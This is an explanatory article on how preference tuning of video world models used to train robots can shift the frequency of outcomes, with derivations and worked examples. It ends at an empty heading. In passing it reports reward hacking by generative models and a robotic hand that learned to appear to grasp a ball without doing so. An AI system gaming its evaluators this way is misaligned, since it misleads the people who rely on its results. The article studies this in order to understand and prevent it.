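# Preference tuning and physical accuracy in world models used to train agents

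## What generative world models are and how agents use them

A generative world model is a neural network that takes a starting observation, usually one or more camera frames, and an instruction or action, then generates video of what might happen next. Robotics groups use these models as a cheap substitute for the physical world. A robot that learns by trial and error needs many trials, which are costly, slow or unsafe on a real machine, as Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*.

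Many of these networks were developed from video generators built for human viewers, and their makers often use preference tuning, which is further training to produce videos that people like. Robots and human viewers need different things from a video, so it isn't obvious that tuning for viewers also helps robots.

### From video generator to world model

Formally, a video generator is a probability distribution over videos. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers adapt these models after their main training, writes the distribution as $p(v \mid c)$, where $v$ is a video and $c$ is the user's input, which can be a text prompt, a first frame, or both. Sampling twice with the same $c$ gives two different videos. In the dominant design, an encoder compresses video into a smaller array of numbers, a transformer network generates video in this compressed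 form, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

A world model adds action. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, make the video depend on three things, which in simplified notation gives

$$p(v \mid o;\ a_1, \dots, a_H;\ g).$$

Here $v$ is the video of the next $H$ steps, $o$ is what the robot sees now, $a_1$ to $a_H$ are the actions it takes in those steps, and $g$ is an instruction in words. For them, a model qualifies only if its futures change with the robot's actions in a way that helps in choosing between those actions, so plausible-looking futures alone are not enough.

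Some world models take only a text instruction, such as "pick up the fruit", which is compatible with many futures, including ones where the robot fumbles. An action-conditioned world model takes the exact low-level commands. Very few futures are compatible with a complete list of gripper movements from a known starting scene. NVIDIA (2025), in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, converted its general video model Cosmos-Predict2.5 into an action-conditioned one using about 20,000 recorded episodes of a robot arm working in a kitchen. Each action is seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how it rotates, and one for how wide it opens. The model generates a short chunk of frames and starts the next chunk from the last frame, so mistakes in one chunk carry over into the next.

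### How a world model learns to predict

Most current models, Cosmos-Predict2.5 among them, learn by flow matching. Take a recorded clip $x$ and an array of pure random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape. Pick a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon.$$

At $t=0$ this is the clip and at $t=1$ it is noise. The straight line from clip to noise has the constant velocity $\epsilon - x$. The network $u$, with parameters $\theta$, receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the conditioning $c$, and has to guess that velocity. The loss is its squared error:

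$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,c,t}\,\big\| u(x_t, t, c;\theta) - (\epsilon - x) \big\|^2 .$$

To generate a video, the program starts from fresh noise and decreases $t$ in small steps of $\Delta t$, each time subtracting the predicted velocity multiplied by $\Delta t$: $x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t \cdot u(x_t,t,c)$.

This produces varied, sharp videos even though the best guess at each step is an average. Many different pairs of clip and noise could have produced the same mixture $x_t$, and the guess with the least squared error is the average velocity over all of them (*Improved Distributional Diffusion Models*, 2026). Close to pure noise, that average points between the possible futures. As the steps go on, the mixture comes to resemble one future more than the others, and the average then covers only clips of that kind.

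Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved two results in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* that make the method work. First, the averaged velocity field carries the distribution of noise exactly onto the distribution of the data. Second, although nobody can compute that field directly, training a model to predict the velocity of one clip at a time gives the same gradients as training it to predict the average, so ordinary training on single clips moves the model toward the averaged field.

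This loss favours the true distribution of futures. Suppose that in the training recordings, when a gripper closes in a certain way near a fruit, it lifts the fruit 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it on the table. A network that minimises the loss shows a lift in 70% of its samples and a miss in the rest. Showing a lift every time would give a higher loss, however good the lifts looked.

There are limits, and they matter because a world model can be wrong before anyone tunes it for preference:

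- The guarantee concerns the distribution of the recordings, which is not quite the distribution of the world. Robot demonstrations mostly show success, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, warn that a model trained only on demonstrations may be too optimistic once a robot strays from them. General video collections are selective too. NVIDIA's filters, one of which grades clips for beauty, kept about 4% of the clips they started with.
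- Real training stops short of the minimum, and the loss counts every part of the picture equally. The few pixels where finger meets fruit often decide whether a task succeeds, yet an error there hardly changes the total. Liu and colleagues found that more training of this kind lowered pixel error slowly, while the model's ability to rank successful action sequences above failed ones stopped improving early.

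### Four uses

The program that chooses an agent's actions from what it observes is its policy. World models serve policies in four ways.

Developers use world models to make training data. NVIDIA took 100 human-guided demonstrations of a robot putting an apple in a bowl and used Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a companion model that redraws existing video, to produce five versions of each with different colours, lighting and backgrounds. The resulting policy succeeded in 24 of 30 real trials, most of them in altered surroundings, while a policy trained with ordinary image alterations such as brightness changes succeeded in 5. Redrawing the video left the recorded actions unchanged, so this use depends less on the model's physics than the other three do. Developers can also generate a wholly new video from an instruction and have a second network infer the actions the robot must have taken.

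Researchers use world models to test policies. The policy receives a generated frame and selects the robot's next movements, the world model generates the result, and the loop repeats until the attempt ends. One such run, real or simulated, is called a rollout. Liu and colleagues use a separate network to score each imagined rollout for success. They estimate how often the policy would succeed on the real robot from the share of rollouts that score above a fixed threshold.

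Generative world models help an agent plan. Hou and colleagues describe this as comparing candidate behaviours by their imagined rollouts. For example, a robot might generate one video for each of three ways of reaching for a fruit, then carry out the reach whose video ends best.

World models also serve as training environments, where a policy practises in generated video. Liu and colleagues improved policies this way, and when tested on a real robot, the improved policies had a success rate across four tasks 20 percentage points higher than the original policies. This is the most demanding use of a world model, because the policy shifts towards whatever behaviour the model shows succeeding.

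The same technology increasingly serves both human viewers and robots. World Labs introduced *Atlas* (2026) as part of an effort to build general-purpose world models that render imagined worlds for creative users and help robots plan. Runway, which sells video generation tools, describes *Praxis-1* as a way to use its video pretraining to control real robots. So a developer's tuning for human viewers can easily end up in a model that a robot depends on.

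### Preference tuning, step by step

A model trained with flow matching on a huge, mixed video collection imitates that collection, including its motion blur, static shots and dull framing. Li and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between data likelihood and usefulness to people. Preference tuning, usually done in stages, is meant to reduce this mismatch.

The simplest stage is more training of the same kind on better videos. NVIDIA sorted selected clips into five groups (object permanence, high motion, complex scenes, driving and robot manipulation), trained a separate copy of the model on each, and merged the copies into one. This stage keeps the same loss but changes the distribution the model imitates. Human taste also influenced this stage, since the company chose between candidate merges by judging quality on a small set of hard examples and then checked its choice with votes.

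The developer then generates two videos $y$ from the same conditioning $c$ and asks a person which is better. The preferred video is labeled $y^+$ and the other $y^-$. An automatic score can also make this choice. VideoDPO, one method that Li and colleagues cover, scores videos on visual quality and fit to the prompt, ranks them, and takes $y^+$ and $y^-$ from the ranking.

Votes are scarce and training needs millions of judgements, so many developers fit a reward model, a network that assigns each video a single number predicting how much people would like it. The standard way of fitting one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which ties the chance of winning a vote to the gap between two scores:

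$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(c,y^+) - r(c,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning. A one-point lead means winning about 73% of the time, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(c,y^+) - r(c,y^-)\big)$ over all pairs. VideoAlign, the reward model NVIDIA used, scores fit to the text, quality of motion and visual quality.

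The last stage changes the video model itself, and two methods dominate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs. Write $p_\theta$ for the model under training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy from before tuning. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left( \beta\left[ \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid c)} \right] \right).$$

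This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the reward replaced by how much more probable the video has become since tuning began. Minimizing it makes winners more probable than losers, relative to the frozen copy. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to that copy. The probability of a finished video is hard to compute for models of this type, so practical versions use quantities from the denoising steps instead.

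Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs a score but no pairs. (The "policy" in its name is whatever model is under training, in this case the video generator. Liu and colleagues used the same algorithm to train their robots' policies.) For one conditioning $c$ the model generates a group of $K$ videos, a scorer gives each a reward $r^{(k)}$, and each video's advantage is its lead over the group average $\bar r$:

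$$A^{(k)} = r^{(k)} - \bar r .$$

The loss then raises the probability of the steps that led to above-average videos and lowers it for the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{(k)} \log p_\theta(\tau^{(k)} \mid c) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\tau^{(k)}$ is the full path of denoising steps from noise to video $k$, and the KL term is a penalty that grows as the model's distribution moves away from the frozen copy's.

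Li and colleagues' survey uses that form. Liu and colleagues also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four videos scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have advantages of −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2 before the division, and roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4 after it. Scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 would give the same result. So when the videos in a group are nearly equal in quality, small and perhaps meaningless differences in score affect the model's training as much as large ones.

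NVIDIA applied GRPO to Cosmos-Predict2.5, using groups of eight videos scored by VideoAlign. It also kept training the model on its fine-tuning videos with the original denoising loss to limit reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

In flow matching, the training target is a recording of something that happened, while in DPO and GRPO with a preference reward it is a judgement about a generated video. Recordings then influence training only through the pull back towards the old model or through an extra term like NVIDIA's. The exact effect on the model's distribution has a closed form, which is discussed with the case that tuning distorts physics. The change of target doesn't by itself show that physical accuracy suffers, because people dislike videos in which solid objects pass through each other, and their votes carry that information too.

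### The missed grasp

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares generated video with recordings of real robots, opens with an example in which a real robot's gripper comes down beside a piece of fruit, closes, and misses. Given the same first frame and commands, an action-conditioned world model generated a video of the gripper picking the fruit up.

That video can be judged on three different qualities. Appeal is how much viewers like a video, including whether it is sharp, smooth, attractive and true to the prompt. A crisp video of the lift could have all of this, and if the prompt was "pick up the fruit", the lift fits the prompt better than the miss does. Physical plausibility is whether a video looks as if it obeys physical laws to someone who doesn't know the true outcome. The lift is plausible, because grippers do pick up fruit and nothing in the frames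 need look wrong. Predictive accuracy is whether a video shows what really happens from that start under those actions. The video of the lift is inaccurate, because the gripper actually misses the fruit.

Appeal, plausibility and accuracy can also differ in other ways. A clip in which the fruit jumps into the gripper before the fingers touch it may look attractive, but it isn't very plausible. A grainy, smeared clip in which the fruit stays on the table has little appeal, but it correctly shows the one thing the robot needs to know. A viewer can judge appeal and plausibility by watching the clip, but judging accuracy requires a recording of the real attempt or some other evidence of what happened.

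Other papers report errors like the one with the fruit. *MiraBench* (2026), another benchmark for robotic world models, includes a recording of a robot failing to grasp a milk carton. The video model Wan2.2 generated a clean lift for the same attempt, with no visual flaw. In an example from *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), the real robot lets go of a cup while the generated robot keeps hold of it. All three errors make the robot look more successful than it was, a tendency called success bias. None of these examples shows that preference tuning caused the bias. Training data full of successful demonstrations could produce it without preference tuning.

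If a world model shows a robot grasping an object that its reach would miss, an evaluation inside the model counts the miss as a success, a planner picks that reach, and a policy trained in the model gets a reward for closing its gripper on air. The policy then does worse on the real robot than in the generated world, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap.

There are three main views on whether tuning a world model for appeal makes it less accurate at the predictions an agent depends on. The first is that it distorts physics, because it rewards what raters enjoy over what would happen. Li and colleagues, for example, describe annotators who favour slow-motion clips because these show fewer flaws. The second is that appeal and physics can improve together, since much of what people dislike in generated video is bad physics. NVIDIA presents its preference-tuned model as both better liked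 and a better simulator for robots. The third is that appeal and accuracy matter only insofar as they help agents. Hou and colleagues write that "predictive quality matters only insofar as it is useful for action". On this view, a world model should be judged by how well agents do with it, which benchmarks such as World-in-World and WorldArena try to measure.

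## The case that tuning for appeal distorts physics

People who vote on generated videos judge what they see, while a robot needs to know what would really have happened. The argument that tuning distorts physics starts from this difference:

1. A world model that learns only from recordings shows each possible future about as often as it occurs in similar recordings.
2. Preference tuning makes a future more probable the more people like it.
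3. How much people like a video depends partly on the events in it, such as whether the robot succeeds, and not only on how the picture looks.
4. Raters don't know the true outcome, so they can't mark a video down for showing the wrong one unless it looks impossible.
5. Tuning therefore makes well-liked events more common in the generated world than in the real one, and an agent that relies on those frequencies makes worse decisions.

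We can derive mathematically exactly how tuning shifts probability between futures, but we have to measure whether, and how strongly, the events in a future affect how much people like it.

### How tuning reweights futures

For a fixed starting frame and list of actions, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the untuned model generates video $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the reward model's score. Tuning searches for a new distribution $q$ that earns high scores without moving far from $p$:

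$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as $q$ gives more probability to videos that are rare under $p$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this objective for flow-matching video models in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, the VideoAlign paper.

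The best $q$ has a simple formula. Putting both terms under one expectation gives

$$J(q) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its total $Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ fixes that and defines

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*).$$

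The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL term is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique best answer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof line by line and traces it to older work that treats control as statistical inference.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, in which the untuned model is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. They were writing about language models. For a world model, the objection is that tuning treats a viewer's pleasure at seeing the fruit in the gripper as evidence that the fruit will be there, which it is not.

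DPO has the same target but doesn't use a reward model. Solving the formula for the score gives $r(x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)} + \beta\log Z$. Subtracting one video's score from another's cancels the unknown $Z$, and putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula produces the DPO loss.

Real tuning only approximates $p^*$. In flow models the probability of a finished video is intractable, so developers usually penalise the divergence between whole denoising paths. This path divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between finished videos, as *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) explains. Training also stops well before an exact optimum. The formula gives the direction of tuning and the distribution it would reach with unlimited training and a flexible enough network.

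### The missed grasp in numbers

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on reward hacking in image models, use the formula to compare two outputs. $Z$ cancels again:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\; e^{\,(r(x_1)-r(x_2))/\beta}.$$

Tuning multiplies the odds between two videos by a factor that depends only on the gap in their scores. Suppose a policy picks up the fruit in 60% of real attempts and the untuned world model reproduces that rate. Suppose also that every video of a successful pick-up scores one point more than every video of a miss, enough to win about 73% of votes, and that $\beta = 0.5$. Tuning then multiplies the odds of success by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, raising them from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 11.1, so the tuned model shows success in 91.7% of its videos.

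The table adds a better policy, then a variant in which people dislike the first policy's failures more. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Policy | Real success | Score gap | Odds before tuning | Odds after tuning | Success shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 91.7% |
| B | 80% | 1 | 4.0 | 29.6 | 96.7% |
| A, with uglier failures | 60% | 2 | 1.5 | 81.9 | 98.8% |

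The 20-point difference between the policies has shrunk to 5 points, which a researcher could easily miss with a modest number of rollouts. In the last row, the ranking reverses. This could happen if policy A knocks the bowl over when it fails, while policy B just closes its gripper on air. Raters would dislike the spilled bowl even more, so the tuned model would hide more of policy A's failures and make the worse policy look better. The failures people most dislike watching may well be the most important ones for a developer to see.

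In this example, the distortion would be the same even if the reward model predicted people's votes perfectly, because the votes record what people like, whereas the agent needs to learn how often things happen.

The size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$ the two policies would show 64.7% and 83.0%, which most users could accept. It also depends on how unsure the untuned model is. If the commands send the gripper far from the fruit and the untuned model gives a pick-up a probability of 0.1%, tuning with $\beta = 0.5$ raises that only to 0.7%, and a future with zero probability stays at zero. An action-conditioned model is therefore fairly safe when it has learned that the commands determine the outcome. The danger is in close calls, such as a grasp a few millimetres off, where the model can't predict from the pixels whether the fingers will hold, so the scores can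 change which outcome it favours.

### When tuning leaves the dynamics alone

The argument fails under a condition that is easy to state. Split each video into its appearance $a$ (sharpness, colour, lighting) and its dynamics $d$ (what moves where, and what happens). Suppose that the score depends only on appearance, and that appearance and dynamics are independent in the untuned model, so that $p(a,d) = p(a)\,p(d)$. Then

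$$p^*(a,d) = p(d)\cdot\frac{p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

$$p^*(d) = p(d)\cdot\frac{\sum_a p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z} = p(d),$$

because the sum in the second line is exactly $Z$. People can prefer warm light as strongly as they like. If the model renders misses in warm light as often as it renders pick-ups, tuning changes the light and leaves the success rate at 60%.

It isn't enough that raters care only about looks. If appearance and dynamics go together in the untuned model, the result becomes

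$$p^*(d) = p(d)\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(a)/\beta}\,\big|\,d\big]}{Z},$$

and dynamics that tend to come with attractive pictures gain probability. For example, suppose half of a model's videos show slow motion and half fast motion, and raters care only about sharpness, which is worth one point. The model renders 80% of its slow videos sharply but only 40% of its fast ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, tuning raises the share of slow videos from 50% to 63%, though no rater has any opinion about speed.

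### Why people's liking depends on events

Tuning on human preferences can make current video models generate less motion. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) report that when annotators compare two videos generated from independent noise for the same prompt, often one is clean but nearly static, while the other has the requested motion along with distorted limbs or flicker. Annotators reasonably pick the clean one, which biases the data toward stillness. Wu and colleagues found a loss of motion after tuning on such votes, as earlier papers had.

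To separate how a video looks from what happens in it, they add noise to two copies of a real video and have the model restore both. The two results share the original's motion and differ in detail, so a vote between them reveals little about which motion people prefer. They also collect votes on short segments, such as one second. In over 60% of pairs, each video won some segments and lost others. A single vote on the whole clip loses that information, which matters because a grasp may succeed or fail in a fraction of a second.

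Judging a video against its prompt favours completed actions. Annotators for Liu, Liu and colleagues compared 182,000 pairs of videos on three criteria, one of which was fit to the text. The checklist behind *VisionReward* (2024), another reward model, covers whether a video meets all the requirements in the prompt and, separately, whether the image quality is stable. A missed grasp loses points for prompt fit, as it should when the customer is a film-maker. A text prompt comes with no true outcome against which to check the video. But scores learned from such votes become a problem when a developer uses them to tune a model whose users want to know whether the pick-up will work.

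Not every appeal score favours calm motion, though. The *VisionReward* checklist includes a question about how dynamic the objects' motion is, so its scores can reward movement. In *PhySA* (2026), a study of walking humanoid robots, four vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, each rated about 100 paired clips for aesthetics. All four gave higher scores to jerkier motion, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.82. The paper's explanation is that the models treated large, energetic movements as confident and smooth, small ones as stiff. The ratings came from models rather than people, and the clips showed walking rather than grasping. Even so, the result counts against the claim that tuning always slows motion, and it supports the broader claim that appeal scores respond to dynamics.

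### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

The worry is much older than video models. Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and Keith Hoskin gave it its modern wording in 1996.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human votes cost too much for the experiment, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and tuned a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell as tuning continued. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

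$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Beyond it, more tuning makes the answers worse by the standard that the smaller reward model was supposed to capture. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and so a later peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart. A feature, such as answer length in their example, can track quality in ordinary cases but stop tracking it at the extremes that tuning produces. In video, smoothness may be a decent sign of realism among ordinary clips, but maximizing it would produce a still picture.

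Their experiment leaves out a separate failure, in which people vote for the wrong thing. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. A larger reward model wouldn't have helped, because it would have predicted the mistaken votes more accurately. The missed grasp is an example of the same failure.

Later work has filled in the picture of over-optimization:

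- Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's judgements serving as the gold standard.
- More votes help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove under simplified assumptions that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Experiments with language models fit this closely. By that rule, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million justifies a KL budget about 1.5 times as large and raises the best gain by about 22%.
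- The usual training of reward models invites exploitation. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, point out that the Bradley-Terry loss pushes winners above losers but puts no limit on differences among the winners. A reward model can give a few good videos wildly high scores because of some shortcut feature, and tuning then heads for those. With $\beta = 0.5$, a spurious lead of three points multiplies a video's odds by about 400. Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good videos and penalise any difference in their scores.
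- Video models can leave the reward model's territory within a few hundred training steps. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, tuned a small video model, Wan2.1, against a fixed reward model that scores the compressed form of a video. With no other restraint, the videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100, while the score stayed high.

The gold standard in the language-model studies measures what raters prefer. Tuning a world model could make its physics less accurate from the first step, even while people's real, unhacked liking for its output is still rising. A developer who stops tuning when human approval peaks therefore has no guarantee that tuning has preserved physical accuracy.

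### Does the penalty contain the damage?

Defenders of tuning reply that the KL penalty is meant to prevent large shifts, and that developers can add a prediction loss on real recordings, as NVIDIA did. They are partly right, since a large enough penalty weight $\beta$ makes the distortion arbitrarily small.

But KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved, not how much the move matters to a robot. In the example, raising the rate of shown success from 60% to 91.7% produces a KL divergence of only 0.26 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Generating three videos and keeping the best-liked one would show success 93.6% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.43 nats by the formula that Gao and colleagues use. In their experiments, KL divergence reached about 10 nats with this keep-the-best method and far more with reinforcement learning. Reversing the outcome of a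 grasp is the kind of small, well-aimed change that, they warn, can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence.

Experiments also suggest that the penalty mostly delays hacking. Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like stopping early, in that the gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point and not on the penalty's strength, though they caution that this may be sensitive to their settings. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise reports that image models trained with and without the penalty showed the same kinds of hacking once they reached similar scores. A heavy penalty also slows the improvement that developers want, as *GRPO-Guard* (2025) notes, so they face commercial pressure to keep it light.

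He and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by penalising only the roughly 10% of samples whose scores look least trustworthy. They flag an image when the main reward model ranks it much higher than two other reward models do. This works against the quirks of a single model, but it probably wouldn't catch the missed grasp, because reward models trained on human preferences would all score the successful video higher.

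A prediction loss on recordings looks more promising in theory because it directly penalises the model for showing outcomes at the wrong frequencies. If an idealised prediction loss, the average of $-\log q$ over true outcomes, is added with a weight of 1 to the earlier example, the model shows 73.5% success for policy A and 87.7% for policy B. Most of the gap between them remains, and even with the uglier failures A reaches only 81.7%, so the ranking stays correct. However, the flow-matching loss is not exactly this quantity, and a developer has to choose its weight without knowing the true score gaps.

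In practice the balance may be hard to strike. When Su and colleagues added a flow-matching loss on real videos, the reward in one run still rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps while image quality fell. Elsewhere in the paper, the reward under the same kind of restraint shows no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. Su and colleagues conclude that when the reward is fixed, the generator either quickly exploits it or gets little useful tuning. They instead keep retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos. This addresses errors in the reward model but not votes that favour the wrong outcome.

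### Is the untuned model already biased?

The other main reply is that critics blame tuning for faults the model already had, since prediction training is limited by the recordings it uses. Li and colleagues observe that video models often favour static scenes or tiny movements before any preference tuning, because limited motion lowers the risk of visible errors. *MiraBench* attributes success bias to training on mostly successful manipulation. *World Models Dream of Success* adds a reason why ordinary training doesn't remove this bias. If the recordings contain only one action for each starting situation, a model can fit them perfectly without learning what a different action would have done. In that paper's experiments, further training on the usual data left the bias largely in place, while adding verified failures reduced it.

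A tuned world model that shows too many successes doesn't prove that tuning did the harm. Only a comparison of the same model before and after tuning can separate the two causes. But this reply doesn't refute the argument, because the formula multiplies whatever odds the untuned model starts with. If policy A really succeeds 60% of the time and biased data lead the untuned model to show 75%, tuning with a one-point gap raises that to 95.7%.

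The same multiplication can also correct a bias. Suppose fast motion should appear in 40% of videos, but an untuned model shows it in only 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$, raters who favoured fast motion by about half a point would bring the tuned model to the correct 40%. So we can't tell from the formula alone whether tuning helps or harms a particular model. That depends on the direction of the untuned model's error and whether raters' preferences counteract it.

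## The case that appeal and physics improve together

Many developers who use human preferences to build models for robots expect this feedback to correct more errors than it introduces. Bad physics is unpleasant to watch, so people tend to vote against it. People also notice errors that automatic scores miss. A model that has learned more about how the world behaves should also make more accurate and better-liked videos.

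The formula behind the objection to tuning also supports the first of these claims. In an invented example, a policy picks up the fruit in 60% of real attempts. An untuned world model shows pick-ups and misses in the right ratio, but in 10% of its videos the fruit floats up into the gripper, which never happens in reality. People score the floating fruit one point below a miss, and $\beta = 0.5$ as before. The last two columns of the table differ only in whether people score a pick-up the same as a miss or one point higher.

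| Outcome | Reality | Untuned model | Tuned, pick-ups liked equally | Tuned, pick-ups liked more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-up | 60% | 54% | 59.1% | 91.4% |
| Miss | 40% | 36% | 39.4% | 8.3% |
| Floating fruit | 0% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

If people like the real outcomes (pick-ups and misses) equally, tuning brings the model closer to reality by removing the floating fruit. If they prefer pick-ups, tuning still removes the floating fruit, but it also removes most of the misses. Tuning on votes can therefore fix errors that viewers can see while adding errors that they can't. Tuning helps a model more if it often shows impossible events.

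### Do people see more than automatic scores?

NVIDIA argues that appeal and physics improve together in *Cosmos 3* (2026), its report on a family of models that generate images, video, sound and robot actions. As models improve, automatic scores bunch together and miss rare failures of physics. On one set of prompts, text-to-video models differed by about 10 points when people judged them, but by only about 4 on PAIBench-G, an automatic benchmark. PAIBench-G averages a quality score, which covers traits such as smoothness and beauty, and a domain score, for which a vision-language model checks physical and other facts.

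The wider spread shows that people distinguish between models more sharply, but not that they do so based on physics. They answered up to 20 yes-or-no questions about each video, some of them on physical laws. Two annotators answered each question, and a reviewer settled disagreements. This supports using people to inspect videos, which is a different task from choosing the nicer of two clips.

Votes also diverged from automatic scores for NVIDIA's earlier Cosmos-Predict2.5. According to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, the version with 2 billion parameters won 33.0% of its comparisons with the rival model Wan2.1-14B and lost 34.8%, while the 14-billion version won 48.6% and lost 31.8%. Yet the two versions had almost the same domain scores: 0.804 and 0.803 from text, and 0.840 and 0.838 with a starting image. Voters may have seen better physics that the automatic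 judge missed, or they may have liked something other than physics.

### What tuning did to Cosmos-Predict2.5

Before NVIDIA merged its specialised copies of the model, voters compared each copy with the pretrained model on the type of video it specialised in, and preferred the copy. NVIDIA had trained the copies with the ordinary prediction loss, so the result supports the idea that learning more about the world makes a model's videos more appealing. It doesn't show that making videos more appealing teaches a model more about the world, which is the assumption that tuning for appeal depends on.

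NVIDIA then applied GRPO to the 2-billion-parameter version in two runs, one starting from the pretrained model and the other from the merged model. Training ran for 256 steps with a batch size of 32. The table gives the average VideoAlign scores before and after training.

| Starting model and input | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, text only | 1.55 → 1.69 | −0.43 → −0.19 | −0.05 → 0.19 | 1.08 → 1.69 |
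| Pretrained, with image | 1.48 → 1.57 | −0.76 → −0.70 | −0.49 → −0.45 | 0.23 → 0.42 |
| Merged, text only | 1.69 → 1.75 | −0.46 → −0.18 | −0.01 → 0.18 | 1.23 → 1.74 |
| Merged, with image | 1.57 → 1.57 | −0.82 → −0.68 | −0.52 → −0.44 | 0.24 → 0.45 |

Voters also preferred the tuned videos on average in every comparison. The reward rose much less when the model received a starting image, probably because the image already fixes the objects, the lighting and the camera angle. A robot's world model nearly always starts from an image, so the smaller gains are the relevant ones. With an image, the merged model's text alignment didn't change. This slightly eases the concern about the missed grasp, because a bias toward completed actions would show up most directly in that score.

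All of these numbers measure preference. NVIDIA reports no physics or robot results from immediately before and after this step. It compares the pretrained model with the final one on PAI-Bench, where the small version's domain score rose from 0.782 to 0.804 for text and from 0.824 to 0.840 with an image. But fine-tuning, merging and GRPO all happened in between, and any of them could have produced the gains.

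The robot results have the same gap. NVIDIA compared its action-conditioned model with the previous generation's equivalent and found that the new model's frames were closer to real recordings. It also compared the model's videos of robots following instructions with those of other developers' models. Neither test compares a preference-tuned model with the same model without the tuning. NVIDIA has good evidence that tuning made the videos better liked and that the finished system is a better simulator than its predecessor, but not that the tuning contributed to the better simulation.

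### Preventing reward hacking

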